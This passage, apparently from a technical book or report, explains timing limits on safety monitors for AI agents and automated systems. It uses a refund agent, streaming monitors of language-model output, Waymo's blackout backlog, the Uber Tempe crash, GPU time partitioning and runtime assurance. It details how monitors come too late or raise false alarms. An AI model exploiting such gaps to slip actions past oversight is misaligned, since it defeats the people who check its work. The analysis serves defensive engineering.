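A monitor can lengthen the check-to-use gap. If the refund agent's monitor takes two seconds to approve a payment, the account record is two seconds older when the money moves. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured how often a correct approval becomes wrong during such a delay. They used five simulated systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and a program that assigns jobs to servers.

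They count an approval's age in control steps, which are the intervals at which a system takes a new reading and chooses an action:

age in steps = delay ÷ length of a step, rounded up

A 2-second delay is eight steps if the system acts every 0.25 seconds. After eight steps, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the initially correct approvals had become wrong, depending on the system.

Their remedy gives each approval an expiry time:

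lifetime in steps = distance from the safety limit ÷ recent change per step

Suppose a network may lose at most 10% of its messages. If it currently loses 6% and that rate has been changing by half a percentage point per step, an approval lasts eight steps. The system uses a fallback for any action whose approval has expired. Expiring approvals this way reduced the share that became wrong to between 0% and 1.8%. It did not reduce performance in the sensor network, the only system for which Shraga and colleagues report the effect on performance.

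The approvals in this test came from an exact program, so the result doesn't show how well the method works with a language model as the monitor. The method also assumes that conditions change gradually, but a refund goes from unpaid to paid instantly, with no warning in earlier readings. The shop therefore needs a condition in the database rather than an expiry time.

### How much time a monitor has

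To prevent harm, a monitor has to meet a time budget:

detection + decision + intervention < time until the harm is irreversible

The budget matters in different ways for three common arrangements.

| Monitor | When it checks | Delay it adds | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Before the action, which waits for approval | Its full running time | Any harm it recognises, if waiting is safe |
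| Streaming | While the model is still producing its output | Usually little | Harm from the part that has not yet taken effect |
| After the fact | Once the action is complete | None | Repetition, or harm that somebody can undo |

The refund agent takes nine seconds in total, one second over the shop's limit, and two of those seconds go to a blocking monitor. The shop could save two seconds by running the monitor and the payment tool at the same time. But suppose that, after the monitor finishes, the software needs 0.1 seconds to act on the result and 0.4 seconds to cancel a payment. The cancellation would then take effect 2.5 seconds after the monitor and payment tool start, when the money has already gone. The shop would meet its limit, but the monitor could no longer stop a payment in time.

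The payment tool guarantees a maximum time for payment, two seconds, but the monitor needs a minimum time before the money leaves. A tool that pays in half a second would still meet its contract but would leave the monitor only half a second. If the tool instead guaranteed to send the money between 2.6 and 3 seconds after the order, the total would be at most eight seconds and the monitor would usually have time to stop the payment. Some reviews would still finish too late because the running time of models varies. With a blocking monitor, a late review delays the customer but never lets an unreviewed payment through.

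Blocking works for payments because nothing bad happens while the money waits. A moving vehicle keeps moving while the monitor runs, and the harm becomes irreversible before the collision, at the last moment when braking can still prevent it. The budget is:

time available = distance ÷ speed − speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Suppose an obstacle is 40 m ahead and the brakes slow the car by 6 m/s every second. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the car needs about 19 m to stop, so braking must start within 21 m, or 1.4 seconds. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), it needs 33 m, so braking must start within less than 7 m, or 0.33 seconds. Driving a third faster therefore cuts the available time by about three quarters. If the monitor needs 0.8 seconds in total (0.3 to detect the obstacle, 0.3 to decide and 0.2 to apply the brakes), the car stops in time at the lower speed but not at the higher one.

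Accuracy tests often miss this kind of failure because they wait for the answer. Chen and Wang had an agent click a notification that disappeared after 4 seconds. The model chose the right target every time but took 5.3 seconds, so it failed every trial in which the screen didn't wait for its answer. When the screen did wait, it succeeded in every trial.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards has received less attention. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found only one whose main contribution was a method for this. Such a review can't stop the refund agent's first double payment, but it can reveal that employees and the agent are paying the same refunds, so the shop can prevent the next one.

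### Monitors that read unfinished output

In a chat service, the text itself may be harmful. *Kelp* (2025) points out that monitors that wait for a complete answer add considerable delay and may act only after the user has seen something harmful. A streaming monitor can act sooner. *FreoStream* (2026) defines it as a monitor that judges each new token using the user's request and all the text so far, then either lets the model continue or stops it.

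*SentGuard* (2026) checks whole sentences instead, because checking fragments leads to unstable judgements and frequent false alarms. It checks each sentence while the model writes the next, and users see only sentences that have passed. It detected 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences, with a false-alarm rate of 7.41%. Ling and colleagues measured a speed of 20 ms per token for a small Llama model. At that speed, a model writes two 20-token sentences in 0.8 seconds and a 500-token answer in 10 seconds.

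The false alarms matter when unsafe answers are rare. At these rates, if 10 of every 1,000 answers were unsafe, the monitor would stop about 9 of them within two sentences, but it would also stop 73 harmless ones.

A monitor that is accurate on complete outputs may be much less accurate on partial ones, because the deciding information may come later. A payment order for $40 and one for $400 begin with the same characters. An explanation that begins with the customer's reasons for a refund may end by rejecting them. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) therefore trains its monitor to predict whether the likely continuation will be harmful. It reports that this monitor made more timely interventions and missed fewer unsafe answers than a comparable one trained to find the point where harm begins.

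Repeated checks also give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly objects to 1% of harmless texts each time it checks, and it checks after each of 20 sentences. If the errors are independent, the chance that it stops a harmless answer is:

1 − 0.99^20 = 18%

As with slow servers, the true figure depends on how often the errors coincide, and here it can be anywhere from 1% to 20%. Developers therefore have to measure the whole process of checking and stopping.

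Some streaming monitors stop an answer before it becomes unsafe. *NExT-Guard* (2026) had annotators mark where the unsafe content began in 300 answers. Two existing monitors, Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM, tended to stop the model before that point, which the paper attributes to overreaction to keywords. But these answers did all become unsafe, so the early stops could also have been good forecasts. A better test would include answers that begin the same way and end harmlessly.

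The refund agent can avoid much of this difficulty because a payment order has no effect until it is complete and the payment tool has received it. The monitor could read the model's explanation during the four seconds it takes to write, and the shop could hold the finished order until the monitor has read the last words. If that takes another half second, the customer gets an outcome after 7.5 seconds, and every payment is reviewed before it is sent. The monitor's 95% accuracy should still apply if it judges only the complete text. If it can stop the model partway through, the shop has to measure the monitor's accuracy again.

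## Operating data and accident reports

The refund agent's timing budget assumes that both models are already loaded and that the monitor is free as soon as the language model finishes. But in real services, operators sometimes unload idle models to save money, and a surge of requests can keep every reviewer busy. Operators' own measurements and accident investigations are the main evidence of what happens in these cases.

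### Cold starts and surges at Salesforce

Salesforce's platform unloads unused models. The 180-second wait that Prasad measured after an idle period came from loading two models one after the other. The embedding model, which converts a question into numbers for searching documents, took 30 seconds, and the language model then took 150. A classifier that needed about 20 seconds loaded in parallel, so it didn't add to the wait.

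The delays in these figures add (30 + 150 = 180), although Prasad writes that such delays compound "multiplicatively, not additively". The total delay is the sum of the startup times along the longest sequence of models that must start one after another. Engineers can calculate it in advance if they know how long each model takes to start and which model waits for which.

Salesforce cut the wait to about 65 seconds, partly by loading the later models as soon as a request reaches the first one. The language model alone needs 150 seconds, so the platform must also have loaded it before the request arrived or kept part of it ready. Prasad mentions preloading and pools of ready models but doesn't say how much time each saved. For predictable traffic, Salesforce loads models on a schedule, which on weekday mornings removed more than 90% of cold starts at peak hours.

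Parallel calls also save time when the models are already loaded. Calling the same models one after another, as the company's older platform did, added 1.5 to 3 seconds, while calling them in parallel added less than 0.1 seconds.

Salesforce's engineers originally used dashboards that tracked each model's speed, volume and error rate separately. The dashboards did not reveal cases in which every model met its own target but the whole agent was too slow, as in the refund agent's nine-second total. The engineers now follow each request from start to finish and record how long each component takes, which shows them where an improvement would help. For example, a classifier that loaded instantly after an idle period would not have shortened the 180-second wait.

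One component's behaviour also affects the load on another. When user traffic rose tenfold, so did calls to the embedding model, because every request needs it. Calls to the language model rose only six- to sevenfold, because an earlier planning step answered some questions from saved knowledge. If a software update stopped the planner from using that knowledge, the language model would receive about 50% more calls during such a surge from the same user traffic.

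The company also replayed 30 days of traffic with more irregular gaps between requests. The 95th-percentile response time stayed within twice its normal value 98% of the time. In the other 2%, three or more models were starting at once. Coordinated loading reduced that share to less than 0.5%. If three models were each starting 5% of the time, independently of one another, all three would be starting together only about once in 8,000 intervals. Such coincidences are more common than that because one quiet period can lead the platform to unload all the models.

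When a model fails, the platform sends the agent an error message so it can try another method, such as reasoning from text instead of querying a database. Prasad reports that agents stayed available more than 95% of the time during partial outages. That figure doesn't show whether their answers were as accurate as usual. The platform also queues and retries the first requests after an idle period, but the study gives no queue lengths or retry counts.

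Salesforce measured its own platform and compared it mainly with its predecessor. The figures are useful evidence of how delays arise, but other companies' pipelines may behave differently.

### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

A queue for remote human assistants caused much of the trouble with Waymo's robotaxis during the San Francisco power outage of 20 December 2025. The outage affected nearly a third of the city and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can cross, and waits for the answer.

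Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks early in its deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. In this larger outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a surge of requests created a backlog.

Waymo at first claimed that the number of stalled cars was confidential, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes how officials questioned it at a hearing. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the state regulator a fuller account. The city's emergency services gave theirs in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the two filings give this sequence:

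| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning electrical substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | City dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for emergency services |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| After 17:14 | A stalled Waymo car blocks an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
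| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives the most reports of incidents with driverless cars |

Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says the total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic.

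Such a queue can grow suddenly. Suppose, for example, that 20 assistants are available and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can handle 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars rarely wait long. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by 10 cars every minute, so after 20 minutes 200 cars are waiting and a new request takes about five minutes to reach an assistant. If demand then falls back to 30 a minute, the assistants need another 20 minutes to clear the queue.

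Testing a single car would not reveal this, because one car can't create a queue. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure".

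The outage may also have slowed the assistants' answers by disrupting the cars' connections. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it disrupted mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights. LightSource quotes a Waymo spokesperson who attributed some of the delays to the outage's effect on local connectivity. In its later explanation to the regulator, Waymo mentioned only the number of requests. The cause matters because extra assistants would shorten a queue but couldn't help a car that had lost its connection.

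The hotline that emergency services use to get a stalled car moved became overloaded along with remote assistance, so it was not an independent backup. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo said at a later hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline.

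Stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistants handle each car separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also tell its cars that a whole region has lost power, so they don't need to ask for help at each dark light (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This message removes the cause of the surge, which is more reliable than hiring enough assistants for the worst case, but it also removes a safety check. How much protection is lost depends on how often assistants told cars not to cross, a figure that Waymo's filing doesn't include.

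The backlog doesn't explain everything that went wrong, because a Waymo car was already blocking firefighters at 14:20, more than two hours before requests surged. The two filings also differ on some facts. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city had records of at least four such incidents and believed its staff had left many others unrecorded.

### The crash in Tempe

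On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

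| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects her |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
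| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's path | The employee takes the wheel |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it stopped using those positions whenever it changed its classification of the object. A single position gives no direction of movement, so the software often treated the pedestrian as standing still. When a classification lasted long enough, the software assumed she would travel along her lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It therefore never predicted that she would walk across the road, although it detected her more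 than five seconds before the crash.

The car had time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 74 metres away and travelling at 45 miles per hour (72 km/h). Steady braking at 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in that distance, and the software allowed up to 7 m/s².

When the software finally recognised the emergency, it held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, and the employee could take over, but the software did not alert her until the second had passed. If its strongest permitted braking could still prevent the crash at that point, the car would brake. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the force of a crash.

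Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the collision, because earlier errors in predicting the pedestrian's path had already used up most of the available time and the software limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have lowered the collision speed from 39 miles per hour to between 30 and 35 under this limit, or to a little over 20 with the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash.

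The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In its shorter *Vehicle Automation Report*, the NTSB gives two reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results are probably optimistic because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The interference was solvable, since after the crash Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority.

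Uber also made its software keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. That version included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much the retained positions contributed.

The table compares what each part of the system did with what Uber intended it to do.

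| Component | Did it behave as intended? |
|---|---|
| Radar and lidar (laser sensors) | Yes. They detected her and reported no faults |
| Classifier | No. It never identified her as a pedestrian |
| Path prediction | Yes. It ignored earlier positions after each change of classification |
| Emergency routine | Yes. It waited one second and then did not brake hard |
| Volvo's braking system | Yes. It was off while Uber's software was driving |
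| Employee | No. She was not watching the road |

The employee looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that her failure to monitor the road was the probable cause and that she could likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision. Supervision mattered because people tend to stop paying attention to automation that usually works.

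### Faulty parts or faulty systems

In *Unsafe at any AUC* (area under the curve, a common measure of a model's accuracy), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings, including the people and organisations that run it. Drawing on Leveson's work, they call safety an emergent property, meaning it arises from how components interact and is difficult to describe in terms of the components alone. Accidents can therefore happen even when every component meets its specification.

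Boeing cited a flight-control system's good record in a military aircraft as evidence that it would be safe in the 737 MAX. The record was real, but it came from a different aircraft with different crews. The system worked differently in the 737 MAX, pilots did not know about important differences, and two fatal crashes followed.

Kroll and colleagues also criticise engineers who multiply the small failure probabilities of individual components and then dismiss the result as too small to matter. They recommend instead identifying hazards, which are states of the whole system that can lead to harm. Engineers can then redesign the system so that those states can't occur, or add controls that return it to a safe state. For Waymo, one hazard would be many cars waiting at intersections at once, whatever the reason.

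A reply from the theory of contracts is that many accidents that seem to come from the system as a whole can be restated as a failed assumption nobody had written down. On this view, engineers need more complete contracts rather than a different theory of safety.

The reply fits the classification problem in Tempe well. Path prediction worked only if an object kept the same classification long enough to show its movement, and the classifier did not guarantee this. Comparing the two components' contracts could have revealed the mismatch before any car went on the road. A commentary on a system-safety mailing list, *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, similarly argues that a proper search for hazards would surely have identified the unsuitable object categories.

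A missing assumption doesn't explain the employee's role as well, because Uber had written the assumption down. Its rules told employees to watch the road and keep their hands and feet close to the controls, but the company did too little to ensure that employees followed the rules. Stating in a contract that safety depends on an attentive person doesn't keep that person attentive for hours. The emphasis that Kroll and colleagues place on organisations explains more here.

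The San Francisco incident supports parts of both views. Waymo's confirmation step relied on assistants answering promptly, which they usually did. A better contract would have stated how many requests per minute the assistants could handle. But engineers can't tell from one car whether demand will exceed that limit. They also need to know the fleet's size, how many assistants are on duty and how many traffic lights might fail together. A component's contract can therefore state the assumption, but engineers have to analyze the whole system to check it.

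During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, city dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. This fits the claim by Kroll and colleagues that organisations often know about a hazard before a disaster but don't act on it.

Naming a missing assumption after an accident doesn't show that engineers would have thought of it beforehand. Calling safety emergent is also of limited help, because it doesn't identify which of thousands of possible interactions engineers should examine. Both approaches need to be judged by the hazards their users find before an accident. These two cases can't be used to compare them that way, because nobody applied both approaches to the same system in advance.

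### Why case reports don't give failure rates

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of failures and a count of the occasions when one could have occurred. Accident reports rarely have both. The NTSB does report that Uber's cars had driven the test route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash. If every trip carried the same risk, one fatal crash in 50,000 trips would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about one in 9,000 and one in 2 million. Uber kept changing its software, and investigators examined this route only because somebody had died there, so even that range is unreliable.

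Uber's crash records from the 18 months before the death gave little warning. They listed 37 crashes and other incidents. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car hit something in two cases, once a bent post and once a parked car. Counting crashes could not have revealed that the software lost track of a person's movement whenever it reclassified them.

The San Francisco figures also don't give a rate. Dividing the 1,593 long stops by the 7,000 dark signals would be misleading, because some stops had nothing to do with traffic lights and one car could stop several times. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with robotaxis, points out that Waymo did not disclose the number of confirmation requests, the response times or the number of cars that stalled at intersections while waiting. Outsiders would need those figures to calculate how often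 the confirmation step failed.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warns that the true number was probably higher because its staff put emergency work ahead of record-keeping. A single ordinary Saturday is also a weak basis for comparison. The power cut itself caused traffic jams and a surge in emergency calls, so the city can't say exactly how much of the disruption Waymo's cars added.

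Records of harmless events would help more than more accounts of serious ones. Uber could have counted how often its software changed an object's classification and then predicted the wrong path, even when nobody was in danger. Waymo could compare requests per minute with the assistants' capacity during ordinary evenings and small outages. These counts would cover thousands of trips and could show safety margins shrinking before anyone was hurt.

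## Design and certification practice

Waymo's robotaxis shared one pool of remote assistants, so each car's wait depended on how many other cars were requesting help. Engineers can state this kind of dependence as an assumption in a contract, or design the system so that the assumption holds. They can reserve hardware for each component, reject requests that would finish late, or keep a simpler controller ready to take over. These measures all reduce speed or capacity, and each ensures a different condition, so one rarely replaces another.

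### Reserving time on shared hardware

Aircraft computers often run several components on the same hardware. ARINC 653, a specification for aircraft operating systems, gives each component its own time slices and memory. *Enabling Scalable Real-Time Certification for AI-Oriented Safety-Critical Systems* (Anderson, Smith and colleagues, 2020) explains that engineers can then verify each component's timing separately, and that aircraft certification relies on this.

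AI components weaken the separation because they need accelerators such as graphics processors. A program usually can't interrupt a calculation on a graphics processor once it has started. A component that starts one just before its time slice ends therefore takes time from the next component.

*TimeWall* (Amert, Tong and colleagues) prevents this with a "forbidden zone" at the end of each slice. If a calculation can take up to 0.4 ms, it can't start in the last 0.4 ms of the slice and has to wait for the component's next slice. The zone's length depends only on the component's own calculations, so its developers can work it out without knowing what else will run.

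The rule was not enough in practice. Copying a picture to the graphics processor never took more than 0.077 ms on that processor, but the program sometimes waited as long as 5.2 ms for the copy. The researchers traced such delays to NVIDIA's communication software but could not find the cause because the code is closed. They added a timer that stops a program from starting a calculation inside the forbidden zone, and a time budget for each operation. If an operation exceeds its budget, the program drops the video frame it was processing.

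The researchers' pedestrian-detection test program needed 78 operations per frame. If each operation independently exceeded its budget 1% of the time, the program would drop 1 − 0.99^78 = 54% of frames. The researchers therefore set the budgets 10% above the 99.95th percentile. The program still dropped 1.6% of frames, or about one every 2.5 seconds at 25 frames a second.

They then ran three copies of the program, first with nothing in the other component's slices and then with programs designed to cause interference.

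| | Other component idle | Other component busy |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 14.81 ms | 14.61 ms |
| Longest response time | 19.40 ms | 16.54 ms |
| Frames dropped, out of 75,000 | 1,212 | 1,238 |

The other component made almost no difference. In a separate test, switching the graphics processor between components still added a delay of about 0.1 ms, because the processor had to save one component's data and load the other's. The delay was nearly constant, so engineers can include it in their calculations.

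The main drawback is idle time, because a component can't use another's slice even when no other component needs it. If the refund agent's language model and monitor had equal, alternating slices on one processor, the model's four seconds of work would take about eight seconds, which is the shop's entire limit.

The length of the slices matters too. Voronov, Tang and colleagues derived a limit on how long a task may wait for the graphics processor, not counting other components' slices:

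longest delay = X + ⌈(X + B) ÷ (S − B)⌉ × B

X is the longest wait for other tasks in the same component, B is the longest time the task holds the processor, and S is the length of a slice. The brackets mean rounding up. If X is 3 ms and B is 1 ms, the limit is 4 ms with 5 ms slices but 7 ms with 2 ms slices, because more slices end before the task runs. Very long slices cause a different delay, because a component must wait through the other components' full slices.

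TimeWall also makes assumptions that other methods have to satisfy. It doesn't isolate memory, and dividing up the cache may not be enough to isolate it. *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore* (2019) cites an experiment in which a task took up to 21 times as long even though it had its own core and its own section of the cache, because the cores still shared the cache's internal buffers. TimeWall also relies on every program to request access before using the graphics processor, and nothing forces a faulty or malicious program to do so. Time slices don't determine which data a task reads either, so engineers may still need to fix the data flow.

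### Isolation on a simulated drone

*On the Necessity of Real-Time Principles in GPU-Driven Autonomous Robots* (Ali, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tests whether isolation prevents accidents. A simulated drone flew through a forest at high speed while one to ten unrelated programs shared its graphics processor. For each number of programs, the researchers simulated about an hour of flight with Linux's ordinary scheduler and another with TimeWall.

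With the ordinary scheduler, the drone crashed more often as the number of programs grew, because its steering decisions came too late. With TimeWall, the crash rate stayed roughly level. It was slightly higher than the ordinary scheduler's when few programs were competing, because the reserved slices limited the drone's software to less time than was available. An hour per setting is a small sample for comparing crash rates, but the overall trend is clear. The drone still crashed with TimeWall because isolation prevents interference from other programs but doesn't correct the drone's own mistakes.

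### Turning requests away

A component with reserved hardware can still receive more requests than that hardware can handle. Admission control accepts a request only if the system can finish it on time without making earlier ones late.

*SLOs-Serve* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models. Each request has a deadline for the first token of the answer and a required pace for the rest. In one example, a server processes six tokens per unit of time and is already writing three answers, each needing one token per unit. Four new six-token prompts arrive. The server has six units of time to read them, and must then write their answers at the same pace as the first three.

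Over six units, the server can process 36 tokens. The three answers in progress need 18, leaving exactly enough for three new prompts. Those prompts bring the number of answers to six, the most the server can sustain, so a fourth would exceed its capacity. A server that reads all the new prompts first interrupts the answers in progress, while one that prioritizes those answers reads two of the prompts too late. SLOs-Serve accepts three new prompts and meets every deadline for both the new and earlier requests.

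It sends the fourth request to another processor or serves it when there is spare time. The guarantee therefore covers only accepted requests, so a shop that reported "every accepted request on time" would also have to report how many it accepted.

In tests on six kinds of application, SLOs-Serve handled on average 2.2 times as many requests per processor as the better of two earlier systems. The tests measured capacity as the highest load at which 90% of requests met their targets, so the 2.2 figure does not measure how often an accepted request is late. The guarantee also depends on a formula for processing time that the researchers fitted to test runs, so it is only as reliable as those measurements.

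A guaranteed pace limits the total time only if the answer's length is also limited, so the shop would have to cap the length of the refund model's answers. It would also have to reserve capacity at the monitor before accepting a request. Otherwise the request could wait in the monitor's queue even if the model finished on time.

Admission control has to refuse or postpone work before the system has committed to it, so it is too late to apply it to a robotaxi already stopped at a dark traffic light. To use admission control during the power cut, Waymo would have had to limit how many cars entered the affected area.

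### Handing over to a simpler controller

Some accepted requests will still get a late or wrong answer. In runtime assurance, an ordinary program monitors a learned controller and switches control to a simple, trusted controller if necessary. The switch must happen while the simple controller can still keep the system safe.

Suppose a learned controller drives a warehouse robot towards a wall, and the fallback is to brake. The switching program checks the robot's position and speed at regular intervals. At each check, it can leave the learned controller in charge only if the distance to the wall is at least:

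v × T + ½ × a × T² + (v + a × T)² ÷ (2 × b)

Here v is the robot's speed, a is its maximum acceleration and b is its braking deceleration. T is the time from this check until the brakes could act on the result of the next check. The first two terms give the distance the robot travels during T if the learned controller applies maximum acceleration. The last term is the distance the robot then needs to stop.

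The robot needs 2.69 m to stop from 2 m/s if it can accelerate at 1 m/s² and brake at 2 m/s², with checks every 0.4 seconds and 0.1 seconds to apply the brakes. Braking immediately from its current speed would take only 1 m. The other 1.69 m covers what the learned controller might do before the program can stop it.

Suppose the robot is exactly 2.69 m away, so the program leaves the learned controller in charge, and the controller accelerates. The next check detects the danger, but the switch takes 0.6 seconds instead of 0.1. By then the robot is moving at 3 m/s and is 19 cm from the wall, which it hits at about 2.9 m/s. The brakes work perfectly, but their guarantee holds only if the robot has enough room to stop, and the late switch left it too little.

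The switching program therefore needs a strict limit on its running time and reserved hardware to meet it. If it shares a processor with the learned controller, a heavy load could delay the controller's outputs and the switch at the same time.

More frequent checks let the robot work closer to the wall before the fallback interrupts it. If the program checks every 0.05 seconds instead of every 0.4, T falls from 0.5 to 0.15 seconds and the required distance falls from 2.69 to 1.47 m. Because the condition depends on position and speed, it also protects against wrong answers, unlike the driving coach's emergency routine, which reacted only to late ones.

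### Occasional misses and slow supervisors

Some late answers do not require an emergency stop. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) limit how far a system may stray from its ideal path, then work out which patterns of missed deadlines keep it within that limit. A rule might require at least nine of any ten consecutive runs to be on time. This is stricter than requiring 90% on average, because it never allows two misses in a row, while the average would allow ten in a row among 100 runs.

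Engineers also have to decide what the system does after a missed deadline. It can repeat the last command or send a command of zero, and neither is always safe. A car will leave its lane if the steering returns to zero in the middle of a bend or stays turned when the bend ends.

A simple controller can also run all the time while a language model adjusts its goals or settings. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys designs in which the model makes these changes every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller acts every few milliseconds. A filter checks the model's settings before they take effect. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps the previous settings.

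Du and Chan argue that the system should stay close to its intended behaviour if the conventional controller is stable, its commands change only gradually with the settings, and the model's errors are unlikely to be large. They call this a design template, not a theorem, and describe the lack of stability proofs as the field's main open problem. Keeping old settings can also be dangerous. A robot told to drive at 2 m/s along an empty corridor shouldn't continue at that speed when people enter the corridor, so the fast controller needs its own way to detect them.

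### When no action is plainly safe

A robot can usually stop as a fallback, but office work often has no equivalent. If the refund agent's monitor is late, refusing the refund harms customers who are owed money, and approving it costs the shop money. The shop can pass the case to an employee, which is safe as long as waiting does little harm, but this would be a poor fallback for an agent that files documents on the last day before a legal deadline.

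The fallback also needs enough employees. If the shop handles 10,000 requests a day and the monitor is late on 2% of them, employees have to decide 200 cases a day. At five minutes each, that is about 17 hours of work, or two full-time employees. If a busy server makes the monitor late on 10% of requests, the shop needs more than ten. As with Waymo's assistants, the fallback is most likely to run short when many requests need it at once.

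The shop could meet its eight-second limit every time by counting "an employee will review your request" as an outcome. The limit would then not cover how long customers wait for a decision, so the shop would need a second deadline for the employees.

Designers can sometimes add a safe action to a task that lacks one. An agent that writes contracts could save drafts for a person to send, and one that deletes files could move them to a folder where they stay recoverable for 30 days. This gives a monitor that responds late time to act, although it doesn't help with actions such as revealing a secret, which nobody can undo.

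### Safe in the worst case, fast in the typical one

Designing for the worst case can make a system slow all the time. In *Functional Uncertainty in Real-Time Safety-Critical Systems*, Baruah, Burns and Griffin (2022) require safety in every case the components' guarantees allow, but consider speed only in typical cases.

In the main application, a vehicle repeatedly checks whether the path ahead is clear. It runs several detectors one at a time, and each detector that reports a clear path also gives the chance that it is wrong. If any detector reports a hazard, the vehicle stops. Otherwise, it multiplies the chances of error and keeps running detectors until the product is low enough. If the deadline comes first, an emergency routine takes over.

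Their example has three detectors:

| Detector | Running time | Highest chance of error, worst case | Highest chance of error, typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| B | 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 4 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Suppose the vehicle's chance of error must be at most one in 100 million within 6 units of time. Running A and then C always achieves this in exactly 6 units. Running A and then B typically takes 5 units, but in the worst case the chance of error is still one in 10 million, and too little time is left to run C.

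The vehicle can do better by checking A's result before choosing between B and C. If A reports a chance of error of one in 10,000 or less, running B is certain to bring the total down to one in 100 million, and the vehicle finishes at 5 units. If A's result is worse, the vehicle runs C and finishes at 6. It always meets the deadline and typically finishes early. If engineers are wrong about what is typical, the vehicle takes longer but is just as safe.

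Baruah and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the best choices, and report that typical cases may need only half the resources of the worst case. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of detectors, so it suits small sets. It also assumes that each detector's running time is known and hardly varies, which rules out a language model that writes answers of any length.

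Multiplying the chances of error is valid only if the detectors fail independently. If fog causes errors in both detectors A and B, the vehicle still meets its deadline but could miss its safety target by a factor of up to 10,000.

### Certifying systems with learned components

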